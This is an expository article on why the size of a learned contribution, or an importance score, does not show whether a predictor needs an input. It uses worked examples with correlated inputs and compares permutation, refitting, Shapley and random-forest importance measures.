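# Why the size of a learned contribution does not show whether a predictor needs it: persistence, correlated inputs and redundancy

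## What importance scores measure and what it means for an input to be replaceable

An importance score is a number used to rank one input of a predictive model against the others. Analysts use these scores to explain what a trained model does, and often to decide which inputs to keep. A score that explains the model well can still be a poor guide to which inputs to keep.

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side in a room, and a model uses their readings to forecast how much electricity the room's heater will use in the next hour. Training happens to put nearly all the weight on thermometer A and almost none on thermometer B, so any score based on the size of each input's effect on the forecast will rank A far above B. But a new model trained without A would forecast about as well, because B shows the same temperature. An input is replaceable when the remaining inputs can supply its information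 in this way. A's high score correctly describes its effect in the first model, but doesn't show whether A is needed for a good forecast.

### Contributions and additive models

The effect of one input is easiest to isolate in an additive model, a model whose prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

$$\hat{y} = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $f_j(x_j)$ is the contribution of input $j$, the part of the model's output that comes from that input. In linear regression every $f_j$ is a straight line. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider class of models, in which the functions can be curves or steps and extra terms can cover pairs of inputs.

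Let the heater model have three terms, for the two thermometers and the number of people in the room:

$$\text{forecast (kWh)} = 2.0 - 0.30\,(A - 20) - 0.02\,(B - 20) - 0.10\,(\text{people} - 2)$$

The 20s and the 2 are the average readings and the average headcount, so each contribution averages zero over the four hours below.

| Hour | A and B both read | People | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of people | Forecast |
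|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 °C | 4 | +0.90 | +0.06 | −0.20 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 19 °C | 0 | +0.30 | +0.02 | +0.20 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 21 °C | 3 | −0.30 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 23 °C | 1 | −0.90 | −0.06 | +0.10 | 1.14 |

Most neural networks and tree ensembles are not additive in this way. Their inputs interact, so no single term gives an input's contribution, and the analyst has to choose a rule for dividing the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much the result can depend on that rule, using a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input, splits the output evenly when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), it assigns the whole output to the second input, even though the model and its prediction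 are the same.

### Magnitude scores

Several commonly used scores are magnitude scores, which measure importance by the size or variability of a contribution or gradient.

Coefficient size comes directly from the fitted equation, where it is 0.30 for A, 0.10 for people and 0.02 for B. It changes with the unit of measurement, so comparing a coefficient per degree with one per person means little until the analyst puts the inputs on a common scale.

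The variance or standard deviation of a contribution measures its spread over the data. The variance is 0.45 for A, 0.025 for people and 0.002 for B. *Beyond Coefficients* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) uses such a score for time series, summing the variances over an input's past values. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) lists related scores, including the Sobol index, which splits a prediction function into main effects and interactions and takes the variance of each.

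The mean absolute contribution is the average size of an input's contributions, ignoring their sign. It is 0.60 for A, 0.15 for people and 0.04 for B. Bosschieter and colleagues treat it as the typical importance score for their class of models.

The mean absolute SHAP value does the same with SHAP values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a single prediction among the inputs and so do not require an additive model. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) says that practitioners in many sciences average these values over their data, sort the inputs and drop the lowest-ranked ones.

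A gradient norm is computed from the output's partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The oldest version for neural networks is the saliency map, which Sarpong and Commey define as the derivative at a single case, often in absolute value. In the heater model, the derivative with respect to A has size 0.30 everywhere, so the gradient score matches the coefficient.

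Once training is over, none of these calculations uses the true outcomes. Ewald and colleagues point this out for variance-based scores and summaries of SHAP values, which use only the prediction function. Someone could work out every number above without knowing how much electricity the heater used, so there is little reason to expect these numbers to show how much an input contributes to accuracy.

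### Sensitivity and necessity

"Importance" can refer to at least two quantities. Sensitivity is how much the trained model's output changes when an input changes. Necessity is how much worse prediction would be without that input.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, distinguish a model's sensitivity to an input from the necessity of that input. In their example, an input has a large regression coefficient but is also highly collinear with another predictive input, meaning that the two lie close to a straight-line relation. Disturbing the first input makes the predictions much worse, but removing it makes them only slightly worse, because the correlated input compensates. They point out that ordinary regression output already includes a measure of each property. The coefficient mainly reflects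 sensitivity, and the t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) mainly reflects necessity. They take no position on which notion is better.

More formal definitions bring out how different the two are. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, count an input as functionally irrelevant if the prediction function never changes with it while the other inputs stay put. That is a fact about one function, and no data distribution enters into it. Their risk-based relevance is

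$$R^*_{-j} - R^*$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest expected error that any model in a chosen family can reach with all the inputs, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest it can reach without input $j$. No particular trained model appears in this expression. It depends on the population, the loss function and the family of models, and the last of these is easy to forget. If one input is the square of another, a flexible model can do without the square, since it can compute it. A linear model can't.

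An importance score can accurately describe a model and still be a poor guide to the world the model predicts. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish a fitted model's reliance on a variable from the variable's predictive value in the population. Kuskova and colleagues describe the same gap in practical terms, explaining that magnitude scores measure how much a variable contributes on average but do not show whether prediction requires that contribution.

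Necessity also differs from informativeness. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers and a disease outcome. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers have any association with the disease. This is a different question from whether the best possible prediction requires a given biomarker, or whether a particular set of the others could replace it. A biomarker can be highly informative alone but add nothing once the others are included.

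### Ways of removing an input

Measuring whether a model needs an input requires removing that input, but most trained models cannot run with an input missing. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brings 26 explanation methods under one framework, and one main difference between the methods is how they handle this problem. The broadest division is between removal without refitting, where the trained model stays fixed and only an input or contribution changes, and removal with refitting, where the analyst trains a new model.

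The crudest ways to remove an input without refitting are zeroing and averaging, which set the input or its contribution to zero or to a default such as the mean. Zeroing the input can give a very different forecast from zeroing its contribution. Setting A's contribution to zero lowers the forecast for hour 1 from 2.76 to 1.86. Setting A's reading to 0 °C instead raises the forecast to 7.86, because 0 °C is far below the average of 20 °C and the model extends its straight line that far.

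Permutation importance is the rise in error when the analyst shuffles one input's values across cases. The shuffled values are all real readings, but they are no longer connected with the outcome or the other inputs. Hour 1 might receive the 23 °C from hour 4 while B still reads 17 °C. The model would then forecast 0.96 from a pair of readings that two working thermometers in the same room would never give.

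Conditional resampling avoids such pairs by drawing replacement values that are plausible given the other inputs. If B is 17 °C, the replacement for A would also be close to 17 °C. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to train a second model to predict the input from the others, shuffle that model's errors across cases, and add them back to its predictions. This scrambles only the part of the input that the second model cannot predict from the others.

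Removal with refitting usually goes by the name LOCO, for leave-one-covariate-out. The analyst fits the model twice, with and without the input, and *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for these methods, reads the difference in performance as the predictive value lost. In symbols, with $L$ for the loss,

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

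where $\hat f_{-j}$ is the new model. Permutation importance has the same form, except that the original $\hat f$ stays in the first term and receives the shuffled input. Details vary. Bladen and colleagues shuffle the column in the training data and refit, instead of deleting it. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tune the training settings once, on the full set of inputs, and reuse them for every smaller model; they concede that those settings may not suit the smaller problem. If they don't, part of the measured loss comes from the settings and has nothing to do with the missing input. Refitting is also expensive, at one training run per input, or several where training involves randomness.

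Refitting the heater model without thermometer A can move B's coefficient from −0.02 to −0.32 and reproduce every forecast in the table. Shuffling A in the original model leaves B's coefficient at −0.02. A can therefore be necessary under permutation and replaceable under refitting, because whether an input is necessary depends on how it is removed. It also depends on which other inputs remain. Either thermometer is replaceable if the other stays, but the model may need at least one of them, so analysts sometimes remove a whole group of inputs and refit.

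### The Shapley value

If two inputs carry the same information, the value of adding one depends on whether the other is already in the model. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, deals with this by averaging. It is an input's average added value over all orders in which the inputs could be introduced:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

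Here $N$ is the full set of $d$ inputs, $v(S)$ is the value of having only the inputs in $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$ in a random order. Suppose either thermometer alone cuts the forecast error by 6 units and both together also cut it by 6. Whichever comes first adds 6 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 3. But an ideal refit after removing just one thermometer would not increase the error.

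The formula does not specify $v$. In SAGE, a method that Ewald and colleagues cover, $v$ is a reduction in prediction error. In SHAP, it is the model's expected output for a single case when only the inputs in $S$ are known, and the resulting values add up to the prediction minus a baseline. SHAP thus simulates the removal of inputs without comparing predictions with actual outcomes, and the mean absolute SHAP value is still a magnitude score.

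The unknown inputs can also be filled in two ways. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known inputs, and the conditional version draws them to fit. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. For a linear model, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the SHAP value as the coefficient times the input's deviation from its mean. The contributions in the table are therefore already SHAP values under the interventional version, with 0.90 for A and 0.06 for B in hour 1. If headcount is unrelated to temperature, the conditional version would give each thermometer 0.48, because knowing either reading determines the other. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to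 the data, and argue that the right choice depends on the application.

### Prediction and causes

None of these quantities is a causal effect in the world. If neither thermometer controls the heater, warming A with a hand will change the forecast but not the electricity use. Raskutti and colleagues separately define an input as causally relevant if setting it to a different value through an outside intervention would change the distribution of the outcome. An input can pass every removal test without being causally relevant in this sense. The field's vocabulary can obscure the difference. Kuskova and colleagues, for instance, use the term "causal scores", but their test for necessity is predictive, in the tradition of Granger causality, which concerns whether the past of one series helps to forecast another. They explicitly make no claim about structural causes.

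They also name three situations in which a large magnitude score can mislead. The first is persistence, the tendency of a series to stay near its recent values, so that neighbouring lags (the value an hour ago, the value two hours ago) carry nearly the same information. The second is correlation between inputs, as with the thermometers. The third is an effect that is large but infrequent, such as that of an open-window sensor that goes off twice a winter. Rarity does not make that sensor replaceable, since the thermometers may be slow to register the cold air. The score can mislead here because it averages over the whole winter, combining thousands of hours in which the sensor made no difference with a few in which it made a great deal.

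## A worked example with two correlated inputs

With only two inputs, every score from the previous section is short enough to work out by hand. Let the outcome be

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$$

Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation $\rho$ is 0.95, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to either. Suppose the model has learned the true relation, so it predicts $X_1 + X_2$. Its expected squared error is then the variance of the noise. Each test below raises this error, and the increase is the score.

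If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, $X_1$ consists of a part that $X_2$ predicts and a part that it does not:

$$X_1 = 0.95\,X_2 + U$$

The leftover $U$ is independent of $X_2$ and has variance $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, so $X_2$ accounts for about 90% of the variance of $X_1$.

### Scoring $X_1$

The contribution of $X_1$ to the prediction is $X_1$ itself, so the variance of the contribution is 1.

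If we zero that contribution without refitting, the model's prediction becomes $X_2$. Its error is then $X_1 + \varepsilon$, so the mean squared error rises by the variance of $X_1$, which is again 1.

Permutation replaces $X_1$ with another case's value, $X_1'$, so the error becomes $X_1 - X_1' + \varepsilon$. The two values are unrelated, so their variances add and the error variance rises by 2. This is twice the rise from zeroing, because the shuffled values add noise.

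Conditional resampling replaces $X_1$ with $0.95\,X_2 + U'$, where $U'$ is a fresh draw of $U$, the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ does not predict. The terms in $X_2$ cancel, so the prediction error is $U - U' + \varepsilon$ and the mean squared error rises by $2 \times 0.0975 = 0.195$.

Refitting without $X_1$ leaves only $X_2$ as an input. The best prediction of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $0.95\,X_2$, so the coefficient of $X_2$ grows from 1 to 1.95. The error becomes $U + \varepsilon$, and the mean squared error rises by 0.0975. In this linear case, a method from Delicado and Peña (2019), *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables*, gives the same number without refitting the model. It replaces an input with its best prediction from the other inputs. Replacing $X_1$ with $0.95\,X_2$ turns $X_1 + X_2$ into $1.95\,X_2$, which is the refitted model.

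Removing both inputs leaves the predictor with only a constant, so the rise in error is the variance of the whole sum, $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.95 = 3.9$.

The Shapley value averages an input's contribution over the two possible orders. If $X_1$ comes first, it cuts the error by $3.9 - 0.0975 = 3.8025$, but if it comes after $X_2$, by only 0.0975. The average is 1.95, and by symmetry $X_2$ has the same value. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives the formula for any two normal inputs in a linear model, which reduces to $1 + \rho$ with these coefficients and variances.

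The scores for $X_1$ therefore range from 0.0975 to 2, even though they all describe the same input in the same exactly correct model. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, keeping both coefficients at 1.

| Score | Formula | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the contribution of $X_1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zeroing the contribution of $X_1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
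| Permuting $X_1$ | $2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional resampling of $X_1$ | $2(1-\rho^2)$ | 2 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.195 | 0 |
| Refitting without $X_1$ | $1-\rho^2$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.0975 | 0 |
| Refitting without both inputs | $2+2\rho$ | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Refit-based Shapley value of $X_1$ | $1+\rho$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2 |

When the inputs are uncorrelated, the scores agree apart from the factor of 2 that comes with random replacement values. As the correlation grows, the scores from contribution variance, zeroing and permutation stay the same, while those from conditional resampling and refitting fall to zero. The Shapley value rises because the sum of two inputs that move together varies more, so there is more explained variance to divide between them. Each input's share of that variance remains one half.

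Removing one input at a time also fails to show how much the pair matters. At a correlation of 0.95, removing either input and refitting raises the loss by 0.0975, which adds up to 0.195 for the two refits, but removing both inputs raises it by 3.9. Two uncorrelated inputs with coefficients of about 0.31 would give the same single-refit increases, but removing both would raise the loss by only 0.195. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, also note that in linear models the joint importance of a pair cannot be recovered from any of the single-input measures they study. The most reliable check they know is to remove or permute pairs and retrain.

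A refit-based Shapley value can be positive even for an input that the true function does not use. If $Y$ depended only on $X_1$, Iooss and Prieur's formula would give $X_2$ a value of $\rho^2/2$, or about 0.45 out of a total of 1. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls this undesirable, but Yasenov and Adams-Cohen hold that sharing credit with a proxy is not an error.

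### The replaceable and irreplaceable parts of a contribution

The pattern in the table does not depend on having two inputs or straight lines. Let $f_j$ be the contribution of input $j$ in an additive model, and let $X_{-j}$ stand for all the other inputs. The law of total variance splits the variance of the contribution in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_j) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_j \mid X_{-j})\big]}_{\text{irreplaceable}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f_j \mid X_{-j}]\big)}_{\text{replaceable}}$$

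Suppose we sort the cases into groups that share the same values of every other input. Within a group $f_j$ still varies, and the other inputs cannot predict that variation. The irreplaceable part is this within-group variance, averaged over the groups. The other part is the variance of the group means. Since the other inputs determine which group a case is in, a model can use them to supply the group mean without input $j$. In the example the split is $1 = 0.0975 + 0.9025$.

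The irreplaceable part is exactly the loss from refitting. Suppose the additive model equals the true regression function, meaning the average outcome for each combination of inputs:

$$m(X) = c + \sum_k f_k(X_k)$$

Under squared error, the best prediction without input $j$ is the average of $m(X)$ given the inputs that remain. The other contributions stay as they are, and $f_j$ gives way to its conditional mean:

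$$m_{-j}(X_{-j}) = c + \sum_{k \neq j} f_k(X_k) + \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid X_{-j}]$$

The two predictions differ by $f_j - \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid X_{-j}]$. The noise is uncorrelated with this difference, so the mean squared error rises by the average square of the difference, which is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f_j \mid X_{-j})]$.

A magnitude score such as the contribution variance gives only the sum of the two parts. A variance of 1 could be 1 + 0, for an input that the other inputs cannot replace, or 0 + 1, for an exact copy of another input. More data will not separate these cases if the analyst looks only at how $f_j$ varies on its own, because the split depends on how $f_j$ varies together with the other inputs.

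The idea of separating what an input shares with other inputs from what it does not is older than most of this literature. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) credits Xu and Gertner with dividing the output variance due to an input into a correlated and an uncorrelated part. However, they divided a different total, which Iooss and Prieur describe as the variance that the input explains on its own. For $X_1$ this is 3.8025, which includes what can be learned about $X_2$ from $X_1$.

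The derivation assumes squared error. With another loss function, the noise may not drop out as neatly, and the refitting loss may not equal a variance. The derivation also assumes an additive model, since otherwise there is no single $f_j$ to split. A similar formula holds without additivity. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the refitting loss for any regression function $m$ as $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})]$, which uses the entire prediction in place of the contribution. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the outcome is a product, $Y = ZW + \varepsilon$, and a third input $Q$ has correlation $\rho$ with $Z$. All three inputs are useless alone, but the refitting loss is $1 - \rho^2$ for $Z$, 1 for $W$ and 0 for $Q$, so $Z$ is mostly replaceable here too when $\rho$ is 0.95.

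The refitted model must also be flexible enough to compute the conditional mean. As with the squared input in the previous section, a flexible family of models can sometimes replace a contribution that a simpler family cannot.

The assumption that the fitted model equals the true regression function never holds exactly in practice, and it probably causes the most trouble. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that error in the estimated importance depends mainly on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible predictor. They also point out that arbitrary training choices can produce models that predict equally well but have different importances. They recommend averaging the predictions of several models and measuring importance once, instead of averaging the importances of separate models, because averaging predictions reduces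 the shortfall.

### What permutation adds, and one apparent contradiction

The same split explains the two tests that replace values at random. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove that permutation importance is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_j)$ in any additive model that equals the true regression function. Permutation importance is therefore twice a magnitude score here, despite its reputation as a removal test. Conditional resampling gives twice the irreplaceable part, because the original and replacement contributions then share a conditional mean, which cancels. Delicado and Peña object that permutation would give an input the same score whether it held exclusive information about the outcome or the other inputs could make up for its absence.

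Gregorutti and colleagues nevertheless report that permutation importance falls as two inputs become more correlated, which seems to contradict the flat row in the table. The difference lies in what stays fixed. In the table the coefficients stay at 1. In their calculation each input's correlation with the outcome stays at some value $\tau$, and so the coefficients have to shrink as the inputs overlap more:

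$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{\tau}{1+\rho}, \qquad \text{permutation importance} = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1+\rho}\right)^2$$

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.95 cuts permutation importance to about 26% of its starting value. By the same algebra, the refitting loss is $\tau^2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which falls to under 3% of its starting value. As the correlation approaches 1, permutation importance levels off at $\tau^2/2$, while the refitting loss approaches zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) likewise finds that permutation importance need not vanish in this limit.

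The score falls because the model had already given each input a smaller coefficient before either was shuffled. Gregorutti and colleagues explain the fall by the similar information that the other input carries when one is shuffled. This is not quite right, because in a fixed additive model the other input's contribution stays the same after the shuffle, so it cannot compensate.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, argue for a score that ignores overlap. They regard the coefficient as the natural measure of importance in a linear model, and they call the shrinkage of the refitting loss "correlation bias". They worry that a user who sees a loss near zero will conclude that the outcome does not depend on the input, so they propose estimating what the loss would have been if the input had been independent of the others. For $X_1$ the answer is 1, the variance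 of its contribution, so the correction restores the magnitude score. That score is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the regression function depends on $X_1$, but it does not help someone deciding whether to stop measuring it. The corrected loss is also hard to estimate without strong assumptions, because it requires predictions for combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur.

### What removal without refitting measures

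Deleting a contribution and checking the error looks like a direct test of necessity. The actual outcomes enter the calculation, unlike in a magnitude score. But a little algebra shows how small a part they can play. Let $e$ be the residual, the outcome minus the full model's prediction, and let $f_j$ average zero. After $f_j$ is gone from the prediction, the residual is $e + f_j$, and the rise in squared error is

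$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e + f_j)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f_j^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e f_j\big]$$

Since $f_j$ averages zero, $\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]$ is its variance. Only $2\,\mathbb{E}[e f_j]$ involves the outcomes.

In an unpenalised least-squares fit, this outcome term is zero on the training data. If the average of $e f_j$ were not zero, the residuals would still contain some of the pattern in $f_j$, and making $f_j$ slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error. This is impossible because the fit already minimises that error. The "removal test" therefore returns the variance of the contribution, which is a magnitude score. Hooker and Mentch use the same property of least squares to prove that the expected permutation importance of a linear model depends only on the squared coefficient and the spread of the input.

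A penalty on large coefficients changes the result a little. Ridge regression adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients to the total squared error, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and leaves some of each input's pattern in the residuals. For a linear contribution with coefficient $\beta_j$ and $n$ training cases, the average of $e f_j$ is $\lambda \beta_j^2/n$, so deletion raises the training error by

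$$\beta_j^2\left(\mathrm{Var}(X_j) + \frac{2\lambda}{n}\right)$$

This is larger than the contribution variance, but it still depends only on the coefficient and the spread. If the inputs have equal variances, deletion gives the same ranking as the magnitude score.

On new data the outcome term can matter more. An input with variance 1 that is unrelated to the outcome and the other inputs might receive a coefficient of 0.1 by chance. Its contribution then has variance 0.01. The residual on new data contains $-0.1$ times the input, so the outcome term is $-0.02$, and deleting the contribution lowers the error by 0.01. Removal without refitting can therefore identify a contribution that is only overfitting, provided the analyst uses held-out cases, but it can't identify a replaceable one. In the two-input example, the residual is pure noise on new data too, so the outcome term is zero and the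 test gives 1 for $X_1$ at every correlation.

### Coefficients, refitting and the t-statistic

Bladen and colleagues derive formulas for permutation and refitting importance in linear regression with any number of inputs $p$. They build correlated inputs from independent normal variables: each input is its own variable plus $\Delta$ times each of the others'. They also take the square root of every rise in error, to put the scores on the scale of the coefficients. With $\beta_i$ for a positive coefficient, the results are

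$$\text{permutation}_i = \beta_i\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i)}, \qquad \text{refitting}_i = \beta_i\,(1-\Delta)\sqrt{1+c}$$

Permutation importance thus depends on the coefficient and the spread of the input, while collinearity shrinks refitting importance roughly in proportion to $1 - \Delta$. For two inputs, the correlation is $2\Delta/(1+\Delta^2)$, so a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about 0.72. Raising $\Delta$ also makes every input more variable, so permutation scores rise with $\Delta$ in their plots. This scale effect would disappear with standardised inputs.

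The quantity $c$ is the coefficient of absorption. When input $i$ drops out, Bladen and colleagues assume that each remaining coefficient grows by $c$ times $\beta_i$. In the two-input example, the coefficient of $X_2$ went from 1 to 1.95, so $c$ is 0.95. For the general case they conjecture a formula, which simplifies to

$$c = \frac{a}{(1-\Delta)^2 + (p-1)\,a}, \qquad a = 2\Delta + (p-2)\Delta^2$$

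The general refitting formula and their final theorem, that the t-statistic equals refitting importance times $\sqrt{(n-1)/\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$, both depend on this conjecture. They found the expression for $c$ by assuming the link to the t-statistic and solving backwards, then checked it against simulations. The argument would be circular if it were used to prove that link.

Older results close the gap. Hooker and Mentch's proof shows that when least squares loses an input, each remaining coefficient grows by the lost coefficient times that input's weight in a regression of the lost input on the rest. If all inputs are equally correlated, these weights are all the same, and the ordinary least-squares formula for them gives exactly the conjectured $c$. Delicado and Peña state the link to the t-statistic as an identity on the training data:

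$$t_j^2 = \frac{n}{\hat\sigma^2} \times \text{(average squared change in prediction after refitting without } j)$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance. When an input is dropped and the model is refit by least squares, the mean squared error on the training data rises by the average squared change in prediction. Ranking the inputs of one regression by the absolute value of their t-statistics therefore also ranks them by this rise in error.

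Bladen and colleagues simulated ten values of $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.99, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 inputs and samples of 20 to 2,000 cases, and ran each combination 100 times. All inputs have the same coefficient, the noise variance is 0.1, and each run has separate training and validation sets. For linear regression, the measured scores match the formulas almost perfectly except in small samples, where refitting importance is too high, especially with many inputs. A standard correction for the number of fitted coefficients removes most of this bias. The observed values of $c$ also follow the conjecture, rising towards $1/(p-1)$ as the inputs become identical, when the removed input's coefficient is split equally among the remaining inputs. With random forests, the match was looser. The design is narrow, with one pattern of correlation and a truly linear relation, but the algebra also supports the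 regression results.

A large t-statistic doesn't mean that removing the input would greatly reduce the explained variance. With noise variance 0.1 and 200 cases, the t-statistic of $X_1$ in the two-input example would be about 14, compared with about 45 if the inputs were uncorrelated. Although 14 is far beyond any usual significance threshold, refitting without $X_1$ would lose only 2.5% of the explained variance. The t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, whereas the loss in explained variance settles at 0.0975.

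### Exact and near duplicates

At a correlation of 1, the two inputs are identical and $Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon$. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 give the same prediction for every case, so all such pairs fit the data equally well. There are infinitely many of these pairs, and their magnitude scores differ widely.

| Coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Contribution variances | Permutation importances | Loss from refitting without either one |
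|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 8 | 0 |
| 5 and −3 | 25 and 9 | 50 and 18 | 0 |

The score of each copy is arbitrary. The thermometers in the previous section were copies of this kind. If each had been given a coefficient of −0.16, the forecasts would have been the same, but the variance of A's contribution would have been 0.128 instead of 0.45.

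The training method determines how the effect is split between the two copies. Ridge regression gives them equal coefficients, because equal shares have the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent without a penalty changes both coefficients by the same amount at every step, so the difference between their random starting values remains after training. The lasso penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, which is the same for every split in which both copies have the same sign. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that no two lasso solutions can give the same variable coefficients of opposite signs. This excludes pairs like 5 and −3, but either copy's coefficient can still be anything from zero to the whole effect.

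A refit-based Shapley value doesn't depend on the split, because it uses only how well each set of inputs can predict the output. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) take the function $10^6 x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is always $10^6$ times $x_2$. The first input has by far the larger coefficient and variance, but both inputs get the same Shapley value because either one determines the output completely.

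Real inputs are rarely exact copies, and at a correlation of 0.95 there is a single best pair of coefficients, but the data determine it only weakly. Moving $\delta$ from the coefficient of $X_2$ to that of $X_1$ raises the squared error by $\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1 - X_2)$, which is $0.1\,\delta^2$. Changing the coefficients from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5 would therefore add 0.025 to the error, against an explained variance of 3.9. The contribution variances would be 2.25 and 0.25, so $X_1$ would look nine times as important as $X_2$. With 100 cases and noise of variance 1, coefficient errors of this size are plausible, because each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.32. The standard error of their sum is only 0.10.

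Additive models with curves allow more arbitrary splits. If $X_2$ copies $X_1$, any curve $h(X_1)$ can be added to one contribution and $-h(X_2)$ to the other without changing any prediction. This problem is called concurvity, which *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines as a function of one input being close to a sum of functions of the others. The ambiguity doesn't always show up. In *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026), four ways of fitting additive models to the same benchmark produced very similar curves, though the paper warns that equal test error does not guarantee this when inputs are correlated.

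Siems, Ripken and colleagues (*Curve Your Enthusiasm*, 2023) try to remove the ambiguity by penalizing correlation between the contributions during training. In their experiments, this made the importance scores less variable without much loss of accuracy. Stable scores are useful, but they are no better at showing which inputs a model can do without. In the two-input example, any two nonzero linear contributions have a correlation of 0.95 or −0.95, so a strong enough penalty would push the model to use one input and drop the other. If it kept $X_1$, the contribution would have a variance of about 3.8, nearly four times the original score, even though a new model trained on $X_2$ alone would predict just as well.

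## Random forests and other tabular models with correlated inputs

In a linear model that has learned the true relation, an input with no effect of its own has a coefficient of zero, and shuffling that input does not change the predictions. A random forest, however, can rely on an input that does not appear in the true function, and both of the usual importance scores can then rank that input near the top.

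A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training cases. At every node, the algorithm draws a few inputs at random, tries thresholds on each, and splits the cases at the threshold that makes the outcomes within each side most uniform. It then repeats this on each side. For a numerical outcome, "uniform" means low variance, and the variance within a node is called its impurity.

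When a tree searches for a split, it considers one input at a time. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) explains that the first split depends only on each candidate input's own association with the outcome, and that later splits account only for inputs already used in the same branch. An input with no effect can therefore be chosen for a split because it is correlated with an input that has an effect.

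An input's impurity importance is the reduction in impurity from its splits, weighted by the number of cases at each node and averaged over the trees. In an example from *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025), two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, take the values 0 and 1 and agree in 80% of cases, and the outcome always equals $X_1$. The outcome has variance 0.25, and a split on $X_1$ removes all of it. A split on $X_2$ leaves two groups with average outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8, each with variance 0.16, so it removes 0.09.

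If both inputs are candidates, the algorithm picks $X_1$ and $X_2$ gets no credit. If each node has only one candidate, half the trees start with $X_2$, credit it with 0.09, and leave the remaining 0.16 to $X_1$. Over the whole forest, $X_2$ then receives 18% of the importance for an outcome that does not depend on it. (Forest scores have a separate defect, which Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, documented: they are unreliable when inputs differ in scale or in number of categories.)

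### The 2008 simulation

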